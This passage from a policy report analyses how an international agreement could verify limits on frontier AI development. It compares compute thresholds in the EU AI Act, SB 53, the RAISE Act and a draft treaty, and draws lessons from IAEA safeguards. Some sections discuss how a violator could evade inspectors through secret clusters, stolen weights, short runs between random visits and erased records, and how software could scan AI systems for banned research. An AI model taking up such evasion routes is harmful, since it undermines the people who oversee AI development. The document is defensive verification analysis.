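He and colleagues found some evidence on this by comparing job levels. Adopting AI raised output by 27 percent among ordinary engineers and by about 40 percent among more senior ones, but the differences between engineering levels were not statistically significant. If AI substituted for experience, the least senior engineers should have gained most. Managers' output rose 86 percent, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. Of all these measurements, this comes closest to showing that AI enables new people to do engineering work, although the managers already knew the product and had expert colleagues to review their work.

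Earlier findings are mixed. He and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped less experienced workers most. In programming, however, experienced developers remain much better at checking and correcting AI's output, and another cited study found that access to AI widens that gap. Heavy reliance on AI may also erode these skills, so a newcomer who starts with AI could take longer to learn to supervise it.

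The newcomer who matters for an agreement is an ordinary programmer who can rent chips but has never trained a large model. Skilled staff at leading laboratories are a poor guide to how much AI would help this person, because they know what to ask for and notice when an answer is wrong. The best reason to expect AI to help newcomers is the growing supply of complete training recipes that AI agents can run and adapt, as they did to set nanochat's record in March 2026. An inspectorate should plan for the capable workforce to grow this way, but the measurements don't show how quickly it will.

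### When AI can do most of the research

Scher argues that automation could eventually make monitoring researchers much less useful. Today, a secret project needs compute and rare experts, so inspectors can look for either. AI companies are trying to automate the work of those experts, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. Anyone with a capable enough AI system can run as many copies of it as their chips allow, so expertise stops being scarce. A violator then needs compute both to run experiments and to run the AI systems that plan them and write the code. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification.

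This point had apparently not arrived by October 2026, when Google reported that people were still involved in its AI research. It could arrive soon, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

Even then, as Scher notes elsewhere in the same paper, a violator would need another scarce input besides compute, namely the weights of a model able to do the research. As long as only a few companies hold those weights, inspectors could monitor the small group of employees with access to them. Inspectors would lose that advantage if a company published such a model or a government stole one, and Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

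People would also still have to start the project, pay for it, obtain the chips and find somewhere to run them. Any of them could report it, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to remain among the most effective ways to find secret projects. Even an electrician who can't tell banned research from ordinary computing could report an undeclared building full of chips, which would be enough for inspectors if the agreement required owners to declare every sizable cluster. But this safeguard is weak if only a handful of people know about the project.

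The law would deter some people from starting. Scher informally guesses that banning frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If it fell to 5 percent, AI would have to make each remaining researcher 20 times as productive to make up for the loss, and the project would still need compute. The METR and He estimates are far below a 20-fold gain, but a project that could run thousands of AI researchers might achieve one.

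Automation may also make interviews with researchers less informative before it makes researchers unnecessary, because an engineer who hasn't read the code can honestly tell an inspector that they know of no banned experiment in it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Human reviewers checked about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those written with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower.

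Scher thinks monitoring AI systems could partly replace monitoring people, and it raises fewer legal and moral objections. On declared chips, software could scan everything an AI system reads and writes for signs of banned research. But running such a system takes relatively few chips, so scanning would be reliable only if it covered almost all the clusters that could run one. It would miss a hidden cluster, and finding one might still depend on someone who had helped build it.

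## Legal texts that define covered developers by compute or by capability

The developers an agreement covers determine who appears on its register of covered personnel. Existing AI laws and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mostly define covered developers by training compute. A fixed compute threshold keeps the register fairly short, but as the compute requirement falls, it misses more and more of the people able to reach the capability it was meant to control. A fixed capability threshold still covers them, but the register grows much faster, and the necessary tests are hard to run in time.

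### Thresholds from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds, which the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced ones and may therefore pose a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

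California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. The legislature first combined it with a test based on compute spending, but lawmakers agreed to replace that test with California's revenue test before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025.

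The draft agreement has much lower thresholds because its purpose is to stop development rather than make it more transparent.

| Text | Compute threshold | Fine-tuned and distilled models | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Covered separately if the change takes over a third of the original compute | European Commission, in its guidelines |
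| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Same one-third rule | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Fine-tuning compute counts toward the total | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As first passed, covered distilled models that cost over $5 million | State legislature |
| Draft agreement, approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | Same threshold | Director-General for 30 days, then the US and China |
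| Draft agreement, ban | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for models older than the agreement | Director-General for 30 days, then the US and China |

The AI Act and the draft agreement both use compute as a proxy for capability. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to persuade the Commission that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much compute it would take to build such an AI, their draft treats any unauthorized training beyond its limits as an attempt to do so.

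None of these texts creates a register of individuals. SB 53 comes closest, by giving whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An agreement to monitor people could start with the list of covered developers and add their technical staff, but how early it could do so would depend on what triggers coverage. EU obligations generally depend on placing a model on the market, although Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that they may also apply to models a company never releases. Under the draft agreement, the trigger is the training run, so inspectors would know about a declared project before it started.

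### Fine-tuned models

The EU's one-third rule exempts most companies that adapt someone else's model. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that many European businesses only modify existing models and that small changes shouldn't burden them unduly. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

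The rule also exempts small teams that reach high scores by post-training or distillation. Distilling R1 into Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train that model originally. Even much heavier post-training can use less than a third of the original compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, estimates that post-training took about 20 percent of R1's total compute, or a quarter of the compute used before it. Under the one-third rule, an outside company that had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 would not have become responsible for R1.

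A proportional rule also becomes more permissive as base models grow. If a base model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a newcomer could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, three times the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming its provider.

The draft agreement avoids this with a flat limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training older models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many with public weights. They accept that no agreement could stop people from using those models, but they think one could prevent large modifications. The R1 distillation would still fall below the draft's lowest threshold, so its developers would not have to declare it. The distillation clause that New York's legislature first passed would not have covered it either, because the fine-tuning cost only a few thousand dollars.

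### Who may change a threshold, and in which direction

The Commission must adjust the systemic-risk threshold when technology changes. It can do so alone through a delegated act, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities, but the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the 2026 amendments to the act as a response to problems such as missing technical standards.

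The lower EU number was easier to change because it appears only in guidelines, which aren't legally binding. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an early working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

In the Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues propose a way to update the systemic-risk threshold. Their advice is independent and not the Commission's position. The regulator would choose a threshold that captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models, check that it has enough staff to assess them, and make the threshold high enough to last until the next review. Since the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold reviewed every six months has to allow for a doubling.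 The regulator would also consider whether the models it had assessed turned out to be risky, and would publish the range it expects for future thresholds so that companies could plan.

They therefore recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They acknowledge that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, but consider lowering it a last resort because that would also capture many old models. They would rather address the spread of older capabilities with other rules.

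That advice suits a regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities, but not an agreement meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach. Each increase in the threshold would leave more of the people able to reach that capability off the register. Evidence of algorithmic progress can therefore justify raising the regulator's threshold but lowering the agreement's.

Under the draft agreement, the Director-General of its technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. That council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval. A six-month dispute would leave the threshold 1.7 times too high if the compute requirement fell threefold a year, and more than three times too high if it fell tenfold a year.

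Signatories may also want to raise a limit once they think development has become safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Having a council of experts decide when to relax the restrictions could reflect progress in safety more accurately than setting a date in advance, but the signatories might not accept the council's verdict.

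### A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP today, the most the draft agreement allows. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it takes ln(100)/ln(*r*) years to fall to 10^22 FLOP, below which training needs no approval. The table shows this time for three rates of algorithmic progress, and how long the training would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025.

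| Compute required | At 1.6-fold a year | At threefold a year | At tenfold a year | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Today | Today | Today | 2 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 73 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1 week |

The one-week figure comes from Scher and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for 10^24 FLOP. Both figures are for chips running at top speed. Real training usually achieves 20 to 60 percent of that speed, so one week would probably become 12 to 37 days.

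After about ten, four or two years, depending on the rate, a small company could reach the capability without declaring anything, so its staff would not appear in a register based on the draft's thresholds. Secret training becomes practical earlier, once the requirement falls to 10^23 FLOP. An undeclared run of that size is still illegal, but a cluster that inspectors don't monitor could finish it in 4 to 12 months at realistic speeds. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will reach that level in about two years.

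Besides restricting research, the draft requires training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, but inspectors would not check the techniques used in smaller runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes this as a gamble that illegal research won't make it possible to train a superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP.

The EU threshold dates from 2023. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in late 2026, which is above the general-purpose threshold but far below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could designate a model with that capability only if it still matched the most advanced models, which are now much better, even though the model could be as dangerous as it would have been in 2023.

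### The growing number of models above a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers each year, because budgets grow and hardware becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above several thresholds by projecting the world's AI compute and dividing it among models of different sizes. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses. The first two counts are cumulative, and the last includes only models released that year.

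| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 32 models would pass 10^25 FLOP over all of 2026. A year later, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably do so in the coming months, which is compatible with that forecast. Projections by Erben and colleagues are much less certain, with intervals that extend from 25 models to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

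The EU's workload may differ from these counts because some models never reach the European market and some image generators may not count as general-purpose. Still, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The median forecast implies about two models per employee at the end of 2026 and nearly five at the end of 2028.

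Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models rather than developers, but one of their assumptions limits how many developers can work at the largest scale. They assume that the largest model each year uses between 5 and 50 percent of all the compute used to train released models. At most two developers could train models of that size if the share is 50 percent, and at most 20 if it is 5 percent.

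Under the economic model's formula, a register based on a compute threshold could miss most of the organizations that a capability threshold would cover. Suppose ten organizations can reach a capability today, each needing just enough compute to cross the compute threshold. In the earlier projection, with constant budgets and a threefold yearly fall in the compute requirement, about 300 could reach it after five years. Cheaper hardware alone would let only about 19 of them afford today's amount of compute, so the other 281 could reach the capability without crossing the compute threshold.

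If each organization had 40 covered employees (an invented figure), the compute threshold would put about 760 people on the register and the capability threshold about 12,000. Smaller teams would reduce the second number more, since those organizations would use newer methods that need less compute. If every budget doubled each year, about 110 organizations would exceed the compute threshold and 1,700 could reach the capability. Both lists would grow quickly, but the compute threshold would still miss the same share of capable organizations.

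### Testing capability before training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit capability, but chose to limit compute because it may be too late to contain a dangerous model by the time anyone can test it. The delay is also a problem for a register of people, because when a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, its developers already know how to build it and some may have left.

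Developers can predict a large model's loss from smaller training runs, but loss has no fixed relationship to a dangerous skill. These predictions also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than success on any one of them. A treaty threshold for a single skill, such as designing a pathogen, would therefore be especially hard to apply in advance.

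Tests of a finished model may fail to bring out its full ability, or may be a poor guide to what it could do in the real world. Training compute is much easier to check. Regulators can calculate it from the chips used and again from the model's size and amount of training text, and the two results typically agree to within a factor of two. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a twofold error is equivalent to less than eight months of progress.

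The draft agreement combines the two approaches: compute determines which projects inspectors visit, and capability helps determine which may continue. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code while staff of the technical body have supervised access to the data. That body can request copies of the unfinished model and pause training if the model shows worrying capabilities. Evaluations of these medium-sized models would also show whether the threshold needs to change. These checks don't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, and a newcomer with a more efficient method would fall below that threshold.

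Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, in order to catch developers who understate how much they used. This could also find honest developers whose very efficient methods keep them below a compute threshold. But it works only if the developer releases the model or lets someone test it.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

Negotiators could agree in advance to lower a compute threshold by a fixed factor every year. Developers would know the future limits, and the signatories would not need a new consensus for each reduction, which matters when either of two rivals can block a change. A schedule would also keep on the register more of the people who can reach a fixed capability than an unchanging threshold would.

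The weakness of lowering a compute threshold on a schedule is that the rate at which compute requirements fall is uncertain. Suppose negotiators lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP threefold a year, reaching 4 × 10^21 after five years. If requirements actually fall 1.6-fold a year, the capability still takes about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is 23 times lower than necessary and many harmless projects need approval. If they fall tenfold a year, the capability takes only 10^19 FLOP, and the threshold is about 400 times too high. Even a cautious schedule could become too strict if a ban on research succeeded, or suddenly too lenient after a single scale-dependent improvement.

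A falling compute threshold soon reaches ordinary hardware. To keep illegal training as slow as before, authorities would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster in proportion to the threshold. If the threshold fell threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would drop to one after two and a half years and to about 7 percent of one after five. Inspectors would then be looking for individual computers, and a register would have to include an enormous number of their owners.

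Another difficulty is that a lower threshold covers models that companies released years earlier. Erben and colleagues mention limiting the rule to models developed after a certain date. This would exempt the developers of obsolete models, but it would also exclude people whose experience with those models could help them build new ones.

### Thresholds relative to the largest models

A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, this rule covers a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, so a regulator could plan its staffing. It also focuses the regulator on developers likely to discover new risks.

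Erben and colleagues identify several drawbacks. Companies can't easily plan when a competitor's next model may change their obligations. A leading laboratory could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large training run. And the method ignores algorithmic progress, so an efficient developer can match the leaders' capabilities while using too little compute to be covered.

A relative threshold rises as leading models use more compute, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If the compute used for leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, a model that was the largest at its release drops below the threshold about a year and a half later. Its developers would then leave the register unless they had trained something larger, just as methods that need less compute were bringing the same capability within reach of others. Under an agreement that capped training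 runs at, say, 10^24 FLOP, the largest new run would stay at about that size, so the relative threshold would barely move.

### Rules based on the developer

SB 53's revenue test defines coverage partly by the company rather than the model. A similar test could use spending on AI research or ownership of chips. Companies would know well in advance whether it covered them, and they couldn't avoid it by dividing their work among several smaller models.

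The study by Erben and colleagues indirectly supports this approach. It describes how hard it has become to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers keep updating their systems, merge models, and train one model on another's output. A rule based on the company avoids that question. It could also cover experiments and internal models that never lead to a large training run, which is useful if inspectors want to interview the people who develop new methods. The register would also change less often than under a rule based on models, because people work for companies.

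Developer-based rules are weakest against newcomers. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so a threshold of $500 million in revenue would exempt most organizations that can afford one. A government laboratory may have no revenue, and a secret project would not report its spending. As the capability gets cheaper, an organization's size becomes a worse predictor of whether it can reach the threshold.

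A developer's wealth is a better guide to where experienced people work today than to where they will work later. An agreement could use a developer-based rule to identify these people, then keep them on the register when they change jobs. The register would then cover someone who leaves a large laboratory for a company too small to meet any of these thresholds, but not a colleague at that company who learned the methods from published papers.

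## The record of IAEA inspectors and their growing workload

Whichever definition an agreement used, inspectors would have to check the resulting register, which would probably get longer every year. The IAEA's workload has also grown since it first inspected a reactor, in Norway in 1962. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of sites it covers rose by 17 percent and the amount of nuclear material by 37 percent. It coped mainly by relying on instruments and national authorities. But few of those instruments would help monitor people, and the number of organizations able to reach a fixed AI capability could grow by 17 percent in a few months.

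### Declarations, measurements, seals and cameras

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at some facilities. The IAEA counts material in significant quantities, and defines one as roughly the amount from which someone could conceivably make a nuclear explosive.

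Most of the information comes from the countries themselves. Governments report how much material they have and where, describe the design of their facilities, and announce transfers in advance. Inspectors then work much like bank auditors. They compare a facility's books with the government's reports and check that the material is really there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation, and sending small samples to a laboratory. At plants that handle material in bulk, such as powder or liquid, the IAEA calculates a balance. In simplified form:

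missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurements are never exact, so analysts use statistics to judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error could explain.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, while cameras and radiation detectors record what happens around it. Inspectors also compare buildings with their declared designs. They wipe surfaces for dust because tiny traces can reveal that a plant has produced material its owner didn't declare.

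The more quickly a country could turn its nuclear material into a weapon, the more often inspectors need to check it. For highly enriched uranium, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that July.

### Growth since 2010

The table combines the IAEA's figures with those in World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The two figures for 2010 and the 2018 figure for material are approximate because they are calculated from published growth rates.

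| | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,170 | 1,314 | 1,367 | 1,388 | – |
| Significant quantities of material | 172,000 | 214,000 | 235,939 | 240,530 | – |
| Inspections and other field verifications | – | 3,011 | 3,136 | 3,155 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Days in the field | – | – | 14,302 | 14,777 | – |
| Surveillance cameras | – | – | 1,376 | 1,359 | Nearly 1,400 |

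From 2010 to 2023, the number of sites grew by about 1.2 percent a year and the amount of material by about 2.4 percent. At those rates, the number of sites would double in nearly 60 years and the amount of material in almost 30. The IAEA already has safeguards agreements with 191 countries, so further growth has to come mostly from new sites and material inside those countries. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, told the IAEA's news service that "our workload will only keep growing" as more countries turn to nuclear power.

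The IAEA visited sites about as often in 2023 and 2024 as in 2018, carrying out about 2.3 verifications per site in each of those years. Each verification had to account for about 7 percent more material in 2024 than in 2018. The drop in 2025 probably has more to do with inspectors losing access to several Iranian facilities that June than with a shortage of staff.

In 2023, the IAEA had just over 275 inspectors. On average, each was responsible for about five sites and 860 significant quantities of nuclear material, carried out 11 verifications, and spent 52 days in the field. About 570 other people in the safeguards department supported them, or about two for each inspector. Some of them analyzed samples, maintained equipment or studied satellite images. Budgeting only for the people who visit sites would therefore badly underestimate an agreement's costs.

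The averages cover very different sites. Some are hospitals with small amounts of material. In 2024, the IAEA had cameras at only 231 facilities in 33 countries, about a sixth of all sites.

The regular safeguards budget was €162 million in 2023, and voluntary contributions added €28 million. The total was about €139,000 per site, or €13,000 per day in the field. The IAEA notes that many of the governments that fund it are under pressure to cut spending, while its legal obligations stay the same. If its budget had risen only with inflation since 2010, it would have had 15 percent less to spend per site in 2023 and 27 percent less per significant quantity.

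New inspectors also take time to train. Eleven completed the IAEA's six-month introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started in March 2025, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Eleven a year is about 4 percent of the inspectorate, and some of them must replace people who leave.

### Letting instruments do more of the work

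Remote monitoring saves inspectors from collecting data in person. By the end of 2024, equipment at 167 facilities in 32 countries was sending data to the IAEA's offices, according to the agency's annual report. Other devices shorten visits. Inspectors can check a newer type of seal on site instead of sending it back to headquarters. A laser curtain can guard a whole storage area, so each cask doesn't need its own seal, and a floating robot checks spent fuel in cooling ponds partly on its own.

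Software has also begun to review the camera footage. The IAEA has authorized image recognition at seven facilities in Canada and says it substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on this task. The agency does not say how many hours or inspection days are saved, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

An inspectorate that buys equipment to avoid hiring people can face a large bill when the equipment wears out. In mid-2025, the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment and other assets, which had cost more than €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than governments have contributed in the past.

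Instruments also depend on a government's continued permission. Unattended equipment was especially useful in Ukraine, where the war has limited inspectors' access. But the IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable for almost a year to visit any of the Iranian facilities damaged in the attacks of June 2025. It could no longer account for the material it had previously monitored there.

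### Short notice and random selection

Inspectors can cover more sites if operators don't know when they will come. Many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement. It lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, ask about fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and visit factories that make sensitive equipment. World Nuclear News reports that inspectors must get access within 24 hours of giving notice, and sometimes within two. Inspectors used this right 140 times in 2017 and 183 times in 2018, when it still accounted for only about 6 percent of all verifications.

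The IAEA considers better random selection essential for using its staff efficiently. But short-notice visits of this kind require a country's consent to an additional protocol. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997, and by June 2025, 47 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements still had not brought a protocol into force.

### Different plans for different countries

The IAEA once planned inspections mostly facility by facility, but since the 1990s it has increasingly looked at each country as a whole. The IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use if the country has an Additional Protocol and the agency finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material. It can then apply integrated safeguards, which combine its ordinary and additional powers to make the best use of limited resources. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima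 Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 74 countries with the broader conclusion at the end of 2022. The IAEA drew it for 75 countries in 2024.

For each of these countries, analysts list the routes by which it could acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class routes of up to two years as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. They give the most attention to short routes and those involving highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. They then choose the cheapest combination of visits and office work that gives them a good enough chance of detecting each step, and one visit can often serve several purposes.

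In 2019, the IAEA began revising this method to make it more consistent between countries, a sensitive issue because some get fewer inspections than others. By June 2025, it had new plans for 45 countries. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The overall effect on field work was "very limited", so although the revision shifted attention to the most worrying routes, it didn't free many inspectors. The revision also had to fit within existing resources, so the lack of a large increase in visits doesn't prove that the old number was enough.

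### National authorities and voluntary help

The IAEA says that its effectiveness depends largely on each country's own system for accounting for nuclear material. It trains the officials who run these systems and shares 411 cameras that belong to national or regional authorities. This spares inspectors much routine work, because they only have to check an accurate national record rather than compile one themselves.

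A dishonest government can leave things out of its declarations. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons program, partly hidden within its declared nuclear program. The IAEA concluded that its methods had worked well for declared material but were poorly suited to finding anything undeclared. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to that failure.

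Governments also help with money, equipment and expertise. In the year to June 2025, 23 countries and the European Commission supported 281 projects, from new detectors to access to nuclear plants for training. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024* describes part of the programme's purpose as providing services and training that the IAEA could not supply from its own resources. Voluntary contributions made up about 15 percent of safeguards funding in 2023. An inspectorate that depends on such help for essential work is vulnerable if a donor loses interest. An AI agreement would face an added difficulty, because the countries best able to supply monitoring tools are also the ones inspectors would most need to watch.

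### An exemption that outlived its purpose

An inspectorate can also save effort by leaving out countries that seem to have little to inspect. The IAEA introduced small quantities protocols for these countries in the early 1970s. Under the original text, such a country did not have to submit an initial report on its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not exercise its right to inspect. Inspectors could therefore do little to check for themselves whether the exemption was still justified.

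In 2005, the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text, but each country had to agree to the change. In 2020, 31 countries still had the old version, and the IAEA's director general asked them to amend or cancel it. In June 2025, 13 still had it.

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues contains a similar exemption, for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Algorithmic progress alone would make such an exemption outdated, whereas nuclear exemptions became outdated only when a country expanded its nuclear activities. Negotiators could avoid the IAEA's problem by making exemptions expire unless the signatories renew them.

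### Lost access and weaker conclusions

Overwork does not appear to have seriously damaged the IAEA's ability to reach conclusions, since the published record suggests that it failed to assess some countries for reasons other than a lack of inspectors. In 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, and all 15 exceptions had the original small quantities protocol. North Korea, which the IAEA leaves out of the 190, has not let inspectors into its main nuclear site, so the IAEA could monitor its program only from outside.

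Member states mostly complain about access too. Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna expressed grave concern that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including highly enriched uranium. It noted that inspectors had reached a conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 despite the war. The European Union stressed legal powers, calling Additional Protocols indispensable for assurance that a country has no undeclared material.

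A shortage of staff could still weaken the IAEA's conclusions without preventing the agency from reaching them. For 61 countries with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could conclude in 2024 only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it had not finished evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. More analysts might have finished some of those evaluations sooner, but other evaluations may have been waiting for answers from governments. The IAEA evaluates its effectiveness mainly through reviews by its own staff, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the typical inspection has become less thorough.

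The Iranian case matters for an AI agreement because more inspectors would not have solved it. An inspectorate with enough staff to interview every researcher on its register could still learn nothing about a country that refused its inspectors entry.

### Why people are harder to account for than uranium

A nuclear material balance works because material can't be in two places at once. If 10 kilograms leave a store, an inspector can measure the loss. But when an engineer takes a training method to another company, the old employer still has it. Inspectors could keep a similar balance of engineers by comparing this year's staff with last year's, adjusted for those who joined and left. This would show who had moved but not what they had taught their new colleagues.

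The IAEA doesn't need a list of everyone who understands uranium enrichment, because that knowledge is of limited use without nuclear material and large, specialized plants. It estimates the technical knowledge of a country as a whole when it works out how quickly that country could build a secret facility. Chips are the nearest AI equivalent to nuclear material, but the comparison weakens as a fixed capability requires fewer of them.

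The IAEA can also plan its instruments before a new nuclear plant opens, because a plant usually takes years to build. By contrast, a team that wants to train a small model can rent servers the same day. At a fuel plant under construction in Japan, inspectors are already checking the building against its design, although the owners don't expect to complete the main building until 2028.

A short project is also easy to miss. Suppose inspectors arrive at random times, at the IAEA's average rate of 2.3 visits a year. The probability that at least one visit falls within a violation lasting *T* years is

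1 − e^(−2.3*T*).

If a violation lasts a year, the chance that an inspection takes place during it is about 90 percent. A training run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100 chips would probably take 12 to 37 days, which lowers the chance to between 7 and 21 percent. Diverted uranium would still be missing at the next visit, but a developer could copy a finished model to a drive and erase the records. Someone who worked on the project, however, will still remember it when an inspector asks a year later.

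The two cases differ most clearly in their rate of growth. The IAEA's sites increased by 17 percent over 13 years. In the economic model, if compute requirements fall threefold a year, the number of organizations able to reach a fixed capability roughly doubles annually, so it would grow by 17 percent in about 12 weeks. At the laboratory experiments' slower rate of 1.6-fold a year, this would take about five months.

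An inspectorate might keep up with rapid growth at first. In the earlier example, ten organizations became 300 in five years. At the IAEA's ratio of five sites per inspector, they would need 60 inspectors, and training 11 a year would produce almost that many. Two years later, about 1,200 organizations would need about 235 inspectors, roughly three times as many as the program could have trained by then. An AI inspectorate could train people faster, but it would have to start years before the extra organizations appeared. The ratio also understates the number of inspectors needed, since an organization may have dozens of employees to interview, and questioning them takes longer than checking a seal.

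Negotiators should expect legal powers to lag even further behind. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's program and the approval of the model Additional Protocol. A compute requirement that fell threefold each year would shrink by a factor of 729 in that time.

Some of the IAEA's methods could still help monitor people. National authorities could keep the registers, as they keep nuclear accounts, and international inspectors could check a random sample of entries. This would save inspectors a lot of work where governments are honest, but it would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited. There is no acceptable equivalent of cameras, seals and remote sensors for monitoring what a person knows, so these tools would save work mainly in monitoring chips.

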